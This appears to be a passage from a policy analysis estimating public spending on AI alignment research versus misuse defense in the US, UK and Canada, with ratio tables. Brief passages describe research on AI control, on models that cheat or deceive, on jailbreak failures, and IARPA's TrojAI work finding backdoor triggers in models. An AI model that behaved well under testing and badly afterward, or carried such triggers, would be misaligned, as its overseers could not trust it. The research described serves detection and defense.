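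It is less clear how much of the research was about alignment. NSF excluded work on securing AI systems against adversaries, so the program contained little misuse defense. NSF wanted to prevent systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes misalignment well, and it welcomed research on interpreting the internal logic of models.

Most of the winning projects, however, dealt with robots, vehicles and other machines that have to work safely in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to stress-test the software of autonomous vehicles, and a team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems.

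Going by NSF's short summaries, only two of the 11 projects are clearly alignment research. One, at Harvard, sought theoretical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behavior. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, studied how to check and enforce safety constraints on what AI systems generate. If all 11 projects received equal funding, these two received about $1.5 million of public money.

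The narrow count is closer to what alignment researchers mean by "alignment", though it misses some useful work. For example, a Wisconsin project on recognizing data unlike anything a model was trained on could easily be relevant to both cars and chatbots. A broader count would include all 11 projects and the full $8.2 million, on the grounds that a car that misjudges an unusual road has failed to do what its owner intended. But that definition would also cover better brakes, and engineers have worried about this kind of failure for as long as they have built automatic machines.

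The yearly figure also depends on whether it counts obligations or spending. NSF planned to make standard grants, which it normally commits in full at the start. The whole first round would therefore count as obligations in one year, while researchers would spend an average of perhaps $250,000 to $330,000 per project each year.

### AI Forge

The main US program today is AI Forge, DARPA's response to the recommendation in the 2025 AI Action Plan. DARPA and NSF developed it with help from CAISI. DARPA's report *AI Forge* sets out the program's research challenges and traces them to a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. In June, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute and received nearly 130 responses.

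DARPA and NSF have not announced a total budget for AI Forge. The only published sums are for individual projects, and they have changed. In its June request to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make "several" awards annually, for projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. A later page, *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which operates the program's website, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project for the first cycle.

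The same page lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or open challenges, and it refers to the first cycle's budget limit in the past tense. The first call has therefore probably closed without any research starting. The page is undated, so awards could have followed. On this evidence, AI Forge has spent nothing on research.

New calls should come about every six months. If each leads to five awards at the $1.5 million limit, the program will commit $15 million a year, which is a rough upper estimate. The same ten projects would cost $30 million at the top of DARPA's original price range, while five projects a year at the bottom of the range would cost only $3.75 million. All of these estimates depend heavily on how many awards "several" means.

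Applicants must estimate the cloud computing or model credits they need but leave them out of the main project budget. The government might pay for these, or AI companies might provide some of them, since part of the program's purpose is to give universities access to the companies' models. A project with a $1.5 million budget could therefore cost the public more than that.

Finding the money in official budgets will also be difficult. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including DARPA, NSF, CAISI, Cyber Command, the Army, the Navy and the intelligence community's research agency. A sponsor may contribute advice rather than money. But if CAISI pays for some of the projects, adding AI Forge's funding to CAISI's full budget would count that money twice.

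DARPA divides the program's 15 research challenges equally among AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. By title alone, the ten under interpretability and control look like alignment research, which would make up two-thirds of the challenges. Two of those titles, "Evaluation of AI Systems for Scientific Discovery" and "AI Provenance for Agile and Reliable Deployment", are doubtful, and without them the share is just over half. The challenges under adversarial robustness are mainly about keeping AI working under enemy attack, so they count as neither alignment research nor misuse defense, like the research on fooling a tank-recognition system.

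Alignment's share of the challenges may not match its share of the money. Each university can propose work on only one challenge per cycle, and the sponsors can choose any number of winners from one area. If most of the first awards went to adversarial robustness, alignment's share of the money would be far below half.

It makes sense to treat AI Forge as shared spending and count up to two-thirds of it, or $10 million of the $15 million upper estimate, as alignment spending. A strict purpose test would exclude the whole program because its stated aim is "breakthroughs in AI for national security". That seems too strict, because NSF's announcement describes part of the control research as groundwork for keeping "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

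The military purpose could still affect how useful the results are outside the military. Research on auditing an AI agent's decisions would probably be as useful in a hospital as in a command center, but research on meeting a particular military certification standard might not help anyone else. DARPA wants to fund work on problems that companies neglect because the solutions have no immediate commercial use. It prefers open-source licenses for the results, which should make them easier to reuse.

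### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched a larger and more clearly defined fund, the Alignment Project, on July 30, 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In its official call, the institute gave two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Both are about misaligned systems, so the fund counts as dedicated spending.

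Some of the projects are only indirectly about alignment. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. That could help developers steer a model away from bad behavior, but it could also help anyone who wants to train a better model. A project led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT is more closely related to alignment, since it applies the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI systems. Such differences are normal in a research fund and too small to justify counting less than the full amount as alignment spending.

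The UK AI Security Institute's alignment research fund had over £15 million at launch, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. New partners added £12 million in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or about one in 13 of those submitted.

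If the £27 million all went to those 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the same average would have cost about £18 million more. Reviewers may have rejected many of them on merit, so the £18 million is not a measure of unmet need, but it suggests that researchers could have used a considerably larger fund.

The project's website now attributes the full £27 million to the first round of grants, but earlier government descriptions left open the possibility that it would also cover a second. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government's February press release, described the money as now available and promised a second round in the summer. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament in March, referred to a consortium distributing "up to £27m".

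The second round does not appear to have happened. Applications are closed, and the UK AI Security Institute says on the website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The £27 million is therefore a one-time total.

#### Who paid for it

The fund has 16 named supporters. Six are public bodies or distribute public money: the UK institute, UK Research and Innovation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The other ten are companies, charities and investors. Only a few supporters' contributions are publicly known.

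| Contribution | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | Private |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud credits | Private |
| Canada | C$1 million, or about £0.5 million | Public |
| Everyone else | About £16 million | Public and private |

The last row assumes that the £27 million includes Amazon's cloud credits. The Government of Canada (2025) lists Amazon among the coalition that provided the original sum, which it gives more precisely as £15.9 million. But *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025), a guide for applicants, gives £15 million as the amount available for distribution and mentions a computing budget separately. If the credits were extra, the unexplained part is about £21 million.

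Subtracting OpenAI's contribution from £27 million leaves at most £21.4 million of public money. The public part is almost certainly smaller, since Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and several others also supported the fund.

For a lower estimate, we can also subtract Amazon's credits, which leaves £16.4 million. If governments provided half of that, the public part was £8.2 million, but the half is a guess. The UK government could settle the matter by publishing what its own institute paid.

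The £27 million is also not fully pooled. The applicants' guide describes grant agreements between a host organization and "the funder(s)", and Canada's contribution pays for Canadian researchers. A government's share can therefore go to its own universities, even though the announcement presents the fund as joint. But British public money may be paying for some of the American projects. A comparison of governments should assign each grant to the country that pays for it, wherever the research takes place.

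The fund also offers venture capital to companies. Private investors supply this money and hope for a return, so it does not belong in a count of public grants.

#### When the money counts

The institute recommended that projects it funds directly last four to six months, while projects in the wider fund could last six to 24 months. It pays researchers monthly, after they have done the work. It had planned to choose the winners in November 2025 but did not announce them until February 2026, so much of the spending probably falls in the 2026–27 financial year.

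Spreading the public part evenly over two years gives £4.1 million to £10.7 million a year. If most of the institute's own projects did finish within six months, the busiest year's figure would be higher and the next year's much lower.

The institute says it can provide £15 million or more in grants, which matches the Alignment Project's size at launch. This may be the same money. If so, some of it came from other funders, and only the institute's own contribution overlaps with its £66 million budget.

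The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* also describes two smaller programs. The Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for research on subjects that include cyberattacks and AI misuse, and the other supports 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI risks. At most, both count as shared spending. The institute gives no total for either, and their cost is probably already included in its budget.

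### Safeguarded AI

*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a July 2025 news story in Transformer, noted that the new Alignment Project was much smaller than Safeguarded AI, a £59 million UK program in the same area. Safeguarded AI is run by ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research it thinks others would not support. The story also estimated that Open Philanthropy alone had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024.

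ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that the original aim was to develop safety standards for "transformational AI". Under the plan, researchers would build a formal mathematical model of the part of the world in which an AI system operates, then write a specification of what the system must and must not do there. The AI would have to prove that its proposed actions met the specification, and a separate program would check the proof. People could then rely on the result without trusting the AI that produced it.

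This fits the definition of alignment research well because it covers both stating what people intend and checking that a system does it. The program also funded six teams from fields such as law, economics and philosophy to study how the technology could fit with social values and democratic decisions.

The call for proposals for the machine-learning part (ARIA, 2025) offered £18 million, nearly a third of the program's budget, to one organization that would host the whole research agenda. Applications closed on October 1, 2025, but ARIA stopped the selection before choosing a winner. In an interview published on November 28 (ARIA, 2025), the program's director explained that many of the capabilities the grant was meant to produce would probably arrive soon anyway.

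ARIA kept the £18 million in the program but moved it to tooling (software for writing specifications and checking proofs), according to *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan by Ammann, the program's current director. In May 2026, ARIA narrowed the program's focus to a broader set of these mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity. In a funding call open until July 1, it asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that researchers could now verify.

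This change could move a large sum from the alignment side of the comparison to the misuse side. Work to prove that software contains no exploitable flaws counts at most as shared spending on the misuse side, like the AI Cyber Challenge. The tools could still help alignment researchers check what an AI system does, but they are no longer the first step toward a single system for keeping advanced AI safe.

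The program has no official split between the two purposes. If the £59 million lasts four years, the program costs about £14.75 million a year, all of which could reasonably have counted as alignment research under the original plan. If half now goes to cybersecurity, about £7.4 million a year remains. A stricter analyst could count none of it, arguing that neither general proof tools nor secure software makes an AI system pursue what people intend.

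The UK may therefore have lost more public alignment funding through this change than it gained from the Alignment Project. The loss is between £7.4 million and £14.75 million a year, while the public contribution to the Alignment Project is at most £10.7 million and probably much less. ARIA still calls the program Safeguarded AI, so an analyst who relied on its name and original announcement would miss the change.

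ARIA dropped the grant because of timing and usefulness, so the change is weak evidence that the agency cares less about loss of control. The tools may also turn out to matter more for alignment than the cancelled research would have. But the count covers what governments fund now, and by that measure the alignment share has fallen.

ARIA's support for the Alignment Project may also be counted twice. If the money came out of the Safeguarded AI budget, it appears in both totals.

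### Canada and other countries

Canada publishes unusually clear figures. The Government of Canada's public database, *Grants and Contributions*, lists an agreement to give CIFAR C$27 million for AI safety research between November 2024 and March 2029, or about C$6.1 million a year. The agreement is part of the budget of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American center, so results for "CAISI funding" can include both.

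AI safety covers more than alignment. The program had 16 research projects by February 2026, and CIFAR has also used it to study fake evidence in the legal system and inequality between languages. Neither topic has much to do with whether an AI system pursues what people intend.

The clearest example of alignment spending is Canada's C$1 million share of the Alignment Project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the money supports four projects at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, which leaves enough to extend two projects. Extending all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so either CIFAR expects some to end after a year or it will need more money.

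Even these four projects vary in how directly they address alignment. Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for guarantees against misaligned behavior when several AI agents work together. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to cheat or deceive. Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests, including successful jailbreaks, which are partly a misuse problem. Yonatan Kahn at Toronto is using simulated physics data to study how AI systems learn, which is basic science with possible benefits for alignment.

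CIFAR funds the four projects through its Canadian AI Safety Institute program, so the C$1 million probably comes out of the C$27 million agreement. The same C$1 million is also part of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Canada announced it separately in July 2025. Adding the three amounts together would count the same grants three times.

For Canada, the low estimate is C$660,000 for the first year of the four projects, about a tenth of the program's average annual budget. The high estimate is the full C$6.1 million, which is certainly too much because the program also funds work on legal evidence and languages. The four projects are a quarter of the program's 16, but they may be smaller than the others.

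Australia joined the Alignment Project in February 2026 through its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but neither government announced how much Australia contributed. The amount could be anything from a token payment to several million pounds. The £27 million already includes the Australian money, so the missing figure affects the split between countries more than the total.

### Estimated public spending per year

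The table combines these estimates for programs that are still active or paying out grants. It leaves out Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which has no new money, and research inside the testing institutes. It also leaves out the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China, as well as any alignment projects that NSF supports through its general AI grants. The total therefore covers a handful of programs in a few countries.

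Pounds are converted to US dollars at $1.30, the rate used for the UK institute's budget, and Canadian dollars at about $0.71. Canada's share of the Alignment Project appears only in the Canadian row.

| Program | Low estimate, $ millions | High estimate, $ millions | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | 0 | 10.0 | Number of awards, and the share for alignment |
| Alignment Project, without Canada's share | 4.9 (£3.8 million) | 13.5 (£10.4 million) | Size of the private contributions |
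| Safeguarded AI | 0 | 9.6 (£7.4 million) | Whether the new focus still counts as alignment |
| Canadian grants through CIFAR | 0.5 (C$0.7 million) | 4.4 (C$6.1 million) | How much of the AI safety research is about alignment |
| Total | About 5 | About 38 | |

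## How large the gap is under different counting rules

The ratio of spending on misuse defense to spending on alignment research has to use sums from the same country and, as nearly as possible, the same year. The $5 million to $38 million total for alignment grants combines several countries, so the calculation has to start from the individual programs. A ratio below 1 means alignment gets more money than misuse defense.

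| Country and counting rule | Low | High | Choice that moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, closely related programs only (2024) | 2.0 | 11 | How many NSF projects count as alignment research |
| US, shared spending added (2025) | 0.2 | 44 | How much federal AI research counts as alignment |
| US, general spending added (2025 to 2027) | 1.6 | 488 | Whether alignment gets general spending too |
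| UK, dedicated spending only (2026–27) | 0 | Unknown | Whether there is misuse spending without a published figure |
| UK, shared spending added (2026–27) | 0.4 | 5.0 | How to class Safeguarded AI |

### Closely related US programs

If only dedicated spending counts, the US totals for misuse defense and alignment are both zero, because the AI Cyber Challenge, DNA synthesis screening and AI Forge all have wider purposes. Calculating a ratio therefore requires a looser rule, applied equally to both sides, that counts in full any program closely related to misuse defense or alignment.

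Fiscal 2024 is the best year for this comparison because the AI Cyber Challenge and NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants overlapped then. The challenge's planned prizes averaged $14.75 million a year. NSF's planned grants, excluding $5 million from private partners, totaled $15 million over two years, or $7.5 million a year. The planned prizes were therefore about 2.0 times the planned grants (14.75 ÷ 7.5).

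That ratio counts every NSF project as alignment research. If only two in 11 qualify, as in the first round, the alignment total drops to about $1.4 million and the ratio rises to 11.

Averaging the prizes also hides their timing. Only $8.5 million of the prize money was for the August 2025 final (DARPA, 2025). If the rest all fell in fiscal 2024, the lower ratio for that year rises from 2.0 to 2.8. The fiscal 2025 ratio would then be undefined, because there would be $8.5 million in prizes but no new money from the NSF program.

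The proposed $6 million for DNA synthesis screening is for fiscal 2027, when the challenge will be over and AI Forge may have begun. AI Forge projects last 12 months, according to GovSignals, so their budgets are already annual. If AI Forge spends the upper estimate of $15 million and two-thirds of it counts as alignment research, the ratio of misuse-defense to alignment spending is $6 million to $10 million, or 0.6. If AI Forge makes no awards, the alignment figure is zero and there is again no ratio.

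Alignment's two-thirds share could also change within a fiscal year. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a presentation by the program's manager, lists the 15 challenges for the first cycle only, and DARPA plans to revisit them every six months.

The challenge's yearly prizes and the screening money together come to 2.1 times AI Forge's $10 million. No fiscal year includes all three programs, so 2.1 is not a current US ratio.

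The sums in this narrow count are very small by federal standards. The 2024 ratio of 2.0 is a difference of about $7 million, which a few grants could close.

### Adding shared spending in the United States

The second US calculation uses fiscal 2025, the latest year for which the official table of computing research reflects money that Congress provided. The misuse side has three parts:

- AI-related cybersecurity research: $199.9 million
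- AI Cyber Challenge prizes, averaged: $14.75 million
- half of CAISI's $10 million: $5 million

Spending on misuse defenses, including half of CAISI's budget, comes to $219.7 million. Alignment research gets the other half of CAISI's budget, $5 million, and some part of the $2,357.4 million in the table's AI category. If 1 percent of that category counts as alignment research, it adds $23.6 million, for a total of $28.6 million. Spending on misuse defenses would then be 7.7 times spending on alignment research.

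The 1 percent is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against one program. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants used about $7.5 million of public money in 2024. The National Science and Technology Council lists $550 million for NSF in the AI category that year, so the program equaled 1.4 percent of that amount. The actual alignment share could be lower, because only some of those grants were clearly for alignment, or higher, because NSF's ordinary AI grants must also include some research on interpretability.

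Counting all AI-related cybersecurity research as misuse defense is generous, because the cybersecurity category also covers privacy and training. A good part of the research arguably does count, since the Council puts "particular emphasis" on secure AI within the category and notes that AI is making large-scale cyberattacks easier.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

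| Change to the 2025 calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| No change | 7.7 |
| Count none of the AI category as alignment research | 44 |
| Count 10 percent of the AI category as alignment research | 0.9 |
| Count only a tenth of AI-related cybersecurity research as misuse defense | 1.4 |
| Add half of DARPA's cybersecurity research | 12 |
| Leave out ARPA-H's cybersecurity research | 5.4 |
| Give alignment a tenth of CAISI's budget instead of half | 8.9 |
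| Use the 2025 budget request for both research categories | 4.6 |
| Use the 2026 request for both, without the finished challenge | 3.0 |

The ratio depends most on the share of the AI category that counts as alignment research. Raising that share from zero to 10 percent lowers the ratio from 44 to 0.9, so that alignment research gets more than misuse defense. The low value of 0.2 in the first table assumes both that 10 percent share and that only a tenth of the cybersecurity research is misuse defense.

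CAISI's budget is hard to divide, but it has little effect on the gap unless the AI category is left out. Counting it separately carries a small risk of double counting, because CAISI's money is probably already in the AI category under NIST. If the 1 percent already includes CAISI's alignment work, alignment spending is $23.6 million and the ratio is 9.3.

Leaving out ARPA-H's $65.9 million removes a possible overlap with the AI Cyber Challenge prizes.

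The official figures in the budget-request row are unstable. For 2025, NITRD originally listed a request of $93.5 million for AI-related cybersecurity research, less than half the later estimate. The two figures may not cover the same programs, because NITRD describes its older series as nondefense spending, while the later figure includes $23.4 million from the Pentagon. The Pentagon money and ARPA-H's $65.9 million add up to most of the difference, so a change in what agencies reported could explain much of the apparent growth.

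NITRD's filing rules also make it harder to separate spending on misuse defenses from spending on alignment research. The rules put research on cybersecurity problems "unique to AI", such as attacks that exploit flaws in a system's goals, in the AI category. Some of that research is about misuse, some is about alignment, and some is about both.

The more believable part of the range is probably 1.4 to 7.7. Those figures apply if 1 percent of the AI category is alignment research, in line with the NSF check, and between a tenth and all of AI-related cybersecurity research is misuse defense. If alignment research were 10 percent of the AI category, it would total $236 million in one year, far more than any known US program could account for. But ordinary grants are hard to search by purpose, so 10 percent can't be ruled out.

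### Adding general spending in the United States

The third calculation keeps the $219.7 million and $28.6 million from the second and adds general spending. ASPR's $3,337.1 million is a request for 2027, two years later than most of the other figures. The 2026 appropriation would be about a tenth higher, but that difference affects the result much less than the choice of how much of ASPR's money to count.

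| General spending counted | Misuse defense, $ millions | Alignment research, $ millions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of ASPR | 253.0 | 28.6 | 8.9 |
| All of ASPR | 3,556.8 | 28.6 | 124 |
| All of ASPR, CISA and Pentagon cybersecurity | 13,956.8 | 28.6 | 488 |
| The same, with other federal computing research counted for alignment | 13,956.8 | 8,468.5 | 1.6 |

Someone who wanted to show that governments neglect alignment could quote 488, but that figure counts general spending only on the misuse side.

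The last row counts it on both sides. Federal computing research came to $11,631.1 million in 2025, or $8,439.9 million without the AI and cybersecurity categories. Much of that won't help alignment researchers. It includes $1.3 billion for managing and analyzing large data sets at the National Institutes of Health, which is about as unrelated to alignment as ASPR's burn treatments are to AI misuse.

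Counting 1 percent of the general programs on each side gives a ratio of 3.2, compared with 7.7 when no general spending is counted, so a broader count doesn't necessarily make the gap look larger.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) budgets £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and plans £60 million a year from 2026–27 through 2029–30. The institute's budget therefore falls by 9 percent and then stays flat, while inflation reduces what it can buy. DSIT's total research budget is meant to grow faster than inflation over the same period. The department says the institute's allocation is enough to maintain current operations, and warns that it may move money between years.

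For dedicated spending, the British figures suggest that alignment gets more than misuse, contrary to the common assumption. The public part of the Alignment Project is between £3.8 million and £10.4 million a year, excluding Canada's share but including Australia's, which is unknown. No British misuse program with a published budget is dedicated solely to misuse. The closest is the institute's Challenge Fund, a shared program with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

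Known dedicated alignment spending in the UK therefore exceeds known dedicated spending on misuse defenses. One or two more misuse-defense programs costing a total of £10 million a year could erase the difference, and the government may well have some whose budgets it doesn't publish.

Adding shared spending for 2026–27 brings the two sides close to equal. Dividing the institute's £60 million equally among its seven research areas gives each £8.6 million. Its two misuse areas together receive £17.1 million, as do alignment and control. Splitting Safeguarded AI's yearly £14.75 million evenly between cybersecurity and alignment adds £7.4 million to each side. Both totals are then £24.5 million, a ratio of 1.0.

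That calculation assumes the British share of the Alignment Project comes out of the institute's budget. If the money is separate, the alignment total rises to between £28.3 million and £34.9 million, and the ratio falls to between 0.9 and 0.7. Even if the Challenge Fund were also separate and spent all £5 million on misuse in one year, the ratio would rise only from 1.0 to 1.2.

How Safeguarded AI is classified affects the ratio more than either fund does. The ratio is 0.5 if the whole program counts as alignment research and 1.9 if it all counts as cyber defense.

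Each extreme British value requires combining several assumptions. An analyst would get 0.4 by counting the institute's autonomy research as alignment, adding the Alignment Project at its highest estimate, and counting half of Safeguarded AI as alignment but none as misuse defense. An analyst would get 5.0 by counting all of Safeguarded AI as misuse defense, adding chemical and biological weapons as an eighth research area, and leaving out control research.

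Calculating a third British ratio would require annual figures for biosecurity and cyber defense spending comparable to the budgets of ASPR and CISA. Each £100 million of such spending, counted in full, would add about 4 to the middle ratio of 1.0, so the British result would be as sensitive to general spending as the American one.

#### Comparing the two countries

The ratios of 7.7 for the United States and 1.0 for the United Kingdom are not directly comparable, because the US calculation includes a table of government-wide research with no counterpart in the UK one. Without that table, the US misuse total for 2025 is $19.75 million, from the AI Cyber Challenge and half of CAISI. The alignment total is $5 million, from the other half of CAISI, and the ratio is 4.0.

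The fiscal 2027 plans could bring the countries closer. The $6 million for screening and half of CAISI's requested $27 million make $19.5 million for misuse defense. The other half of CAISI's request and $10 million from AI Forge make $23.5 million for alignment, so the ratio of misuse to alignment spending is 0.8. That ratio depends on Congress approving the request and AI Forge making enough awards. If AI Forge makes none and only a tenth of CAISI's work is alignment research, the ratio is 7.2, with the misuse total unchanged.

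A ratio also doesn't show how much each country spends. At $1.30 to the pound, the UK's £24.5 million for alignment is about $32 million, slightly more than the $28.6 million estimated for the United States in 2025. The British government spends about a quarter as much overall as the US government, so if these estimates are roughly right, alignment takes a considerably larger share of the British budget.

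### Ratios already in circulation

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers by Lee, gives a far larger ratio of 8,000 to 1. It compares about $800 billion of US military spending with $0.1 billion for AI alignment. Lee argues that the two budgets should reflect the sizes of the risks.

The $0.1 billion figure covers AI safety funding worldwide, not just US government spending. Lee's notes cite an estimate of $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion from McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), a post that McAleese updated in January 2025. The updated total for 2024 is $111.2 million, of which $63.6 million came from Open Philanthropy. A reader's table under the post totals $189 million, partly because it adds the safety teams at AI companies and an assumed $20 million from a UK government taskforce.

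The only government program listed by name in the $111.2 million total is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, at $10 million. About $7.5 million of that $10 million is public money, which is 7 percent of the total. Lee compares one government's military budget with worldwide spending by mostly private funders.

This correction makes the ratio larger. Half of CAISI's budget plus the NSF money comes to $12.5 million of US public spending on alignment in 2024, which gives a ratio of 64,000. With the $28.6 million estimate for 2025, the ratio is 28,000.

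Lee also cites a $10 million budget for the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Four senators had asked appropriators for the same amount in January 2024 to set up the institute, according to Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). Lee acknowledges that the institute did not focus on the risk of AI taking over, so its whole budget would be a poor measure of alignment spending.

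The military figure is out of date too. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists a request of $1,450 billion. Using that figure in Lee's calculation, with alignment spending unchanged, raises the ratio from 8,000 to 14,500.

Whichever figures are used, Lee's ratio is almost useless for measuring spending on misuse defense, because it compares spending on alignment with spending on preparing for war. The Pentagon's cybersecurity request for 2025 was less than 1 percent of $800 billion.

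Lee uses the ratio to work out what someone would have to believe about AI risk to justify the budgets. Lee assumes that the military risk to a country like the United States is no worse than an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Dividing 8 percent by the ratio of 8,000 gives 0.001 percent, the highest chance of an AI catastrophe of that size that would justify the budgets. In the surveys Lee cites, the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predictions) put the chance at 2.1 percent, and AI experts put it higher.

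Lee then argues that a policymaker who puts the risk at 0.001 percent must be at least 99.95 percent sure of never adopting the experts' view that it is 2 percent. A 0.05 percent chance of later adopting that view would by itself contribute 0.001 percent to the policymaker's estimate (0.0005 × 0.02).

Readers objected that a budget should depend on what extra money would achieve, and that nobody had a concrete plan for spending so much on alignment. Lee replied that if there is a 50 percent chance that alignment money works as well as military money, its expected benefit is at least half as large, so the uncertainty can't explain a gap of thousands of times. That follows if the 50 percent estimate is right, but the critics doubt that estimate. The Alignment Project's many unfunded applications are not evidence that the field could use billions.

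Chaudhry (2025), in *AI-Military Integration Under President Trump*, puts military AI spending at 20 or 50 times other government AI spending, depending on the method. This ratio doesn't compare spending on misuse defense with spending on alignment research. Both ratios involve security, but military AI includes systems for identifying targets and steering ships, which are neither misuse defense nor alignment research.

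The claim also doesn't fit federal research budgets. In 2025 the Pentagon and DARPA had $753.8 million of the $2,357.4 million in the AI research category, so other agencies together had more than twice as much. Chaudhry may be including contracts for AI products and services. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* that spending on federal AI contracts centers on the Defense Department.

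None of these works estimates what governments spend on alignment in 2025 or 2026. DSIT's plan is the closest official source for those years, but it gives only a single total for the whole AI Security Institute.

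## What public figures miss, and what spending says about priorities

Even complete official totals would miss part of what governments do. Some programs are secret, and agencies borrow staff and computers from one another. Officials also sometimes cancel grants after announcing them, or publish the figures late. Some of these problems make the spending gap look larger than it is, and others make it look smaller.

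| Source of error | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classified programs | Misuse defense looks too small | Indirect, with no amounts |
| Borrowed staff and computing | Alignment research looks too small | Two examples |
| Canceled or unspent grants | Both sides look too large | Better for misuse than for alignment |
| Late publication | Alignment research looks too small | Weak |

### Classified programs

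The fiscal 2027 request for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and much other US intelligence work, is $81.9 billion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) will not publish a breakdown of the classified part, according to its press release *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). Within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, ODNI must disclose the amount Congress actually provided, again as a single total. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* lists another $50.0 billion for military intelligence, with all details secret.

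The Department of War also lists $35.3 billion for secret programs in fiscal 2025, a quarter of its research budget, and requests $58.7 billion for 2027. These sums probably overlap with the intelligence budgets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* reports that $52.3 billion of the Air Force department's 2027 request would go straight to other agencies, much of it for secret intelligence programs. Adding the totals would therefore count some money twice.

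Most of the relevant secret spending probably goes to misuse defense, because intelligence and military agencies were protecting networks and tracking foreign hackers long before anyone worried about misaligned AI. The public evidence is indirect. The Pentagon withholds the details of at least half of its information technology budget, and HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* describes classified programs as a "significant portion" of one $1.7 billion DARPA budget line. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, so the British figures may well omit more spending on misuse defense than on alignment research.

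Secrecy also hides spending on some work close to alignment. In 2020, the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started TrojAI, a program to find hidden backdoors, or "trojans", that make an AI model misbehave in response to a particular trigger. IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the National Intelligence Program funds all of ODNI. TrojAI's cost is therefore included in the single total published for the National Intelligence Program.

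TrojAI was meant to protect AI systems from sabotage, a purpose that fits neither misuse defense nor alignment research, but its methods are more relevant to alignment. Some teams searched a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, for statistical oddities, and others worked backward to find the trigger. Alignment researchers need similar tools to catch a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterward. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), also describes "natural" trojans that nobody planted, such as a model associating cows with grassy backgrounds. It concludes that some of the program's methods can help find and fix safety flaws of this kind.

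A small amount of secret spending on alignment would change the ratio more than the same amount of secret spending on misuse defense, because the public alignment total is much smaller. A tenth of 1 percent of the Pentagon's classified research budget for 2025 is $35.3 million. If that went to misuse defense, the US ratio for that year would rise from 7.7 to 8.9. If it went to alignment, the ratio would fall to 3.4. Secret budgets probably include more money for misuse defense than for alignment, but the true ratio could still be lower than the public one.

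### Borrowed staff, canceled grants and late figures

TrojAI is also an example of agencies sharing staff. Reese and colleagues list at least ten people from NIST and seven from Sandia National Laboratories on the testing teams, and NIST hosted the public leaderboard. The cost of NIST's staff is in a general research budget if NIST paid them itself, or in the intelligence budget if IARPA reimbursed NIST. Either way, a list of alignment programs would not include it.

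The Alignment Project offers its grantees similar support. In addition to the grant, the UK AI Security Institute can provide time with one of its alignment researchers and computing power, some of which companies supply.

These contributions are probably small. If ten NIST employees each spent a quarter of their time on TrojAI, at the $350,000 a year that the Institute for Progress assumed for each CAISI employee, the cost would be just under $0.9 million a year. Misuse programs also borrow staff, such as the FBI agents who investigate suspicious DNA orders, so the case that this error affects alignment more is weak.

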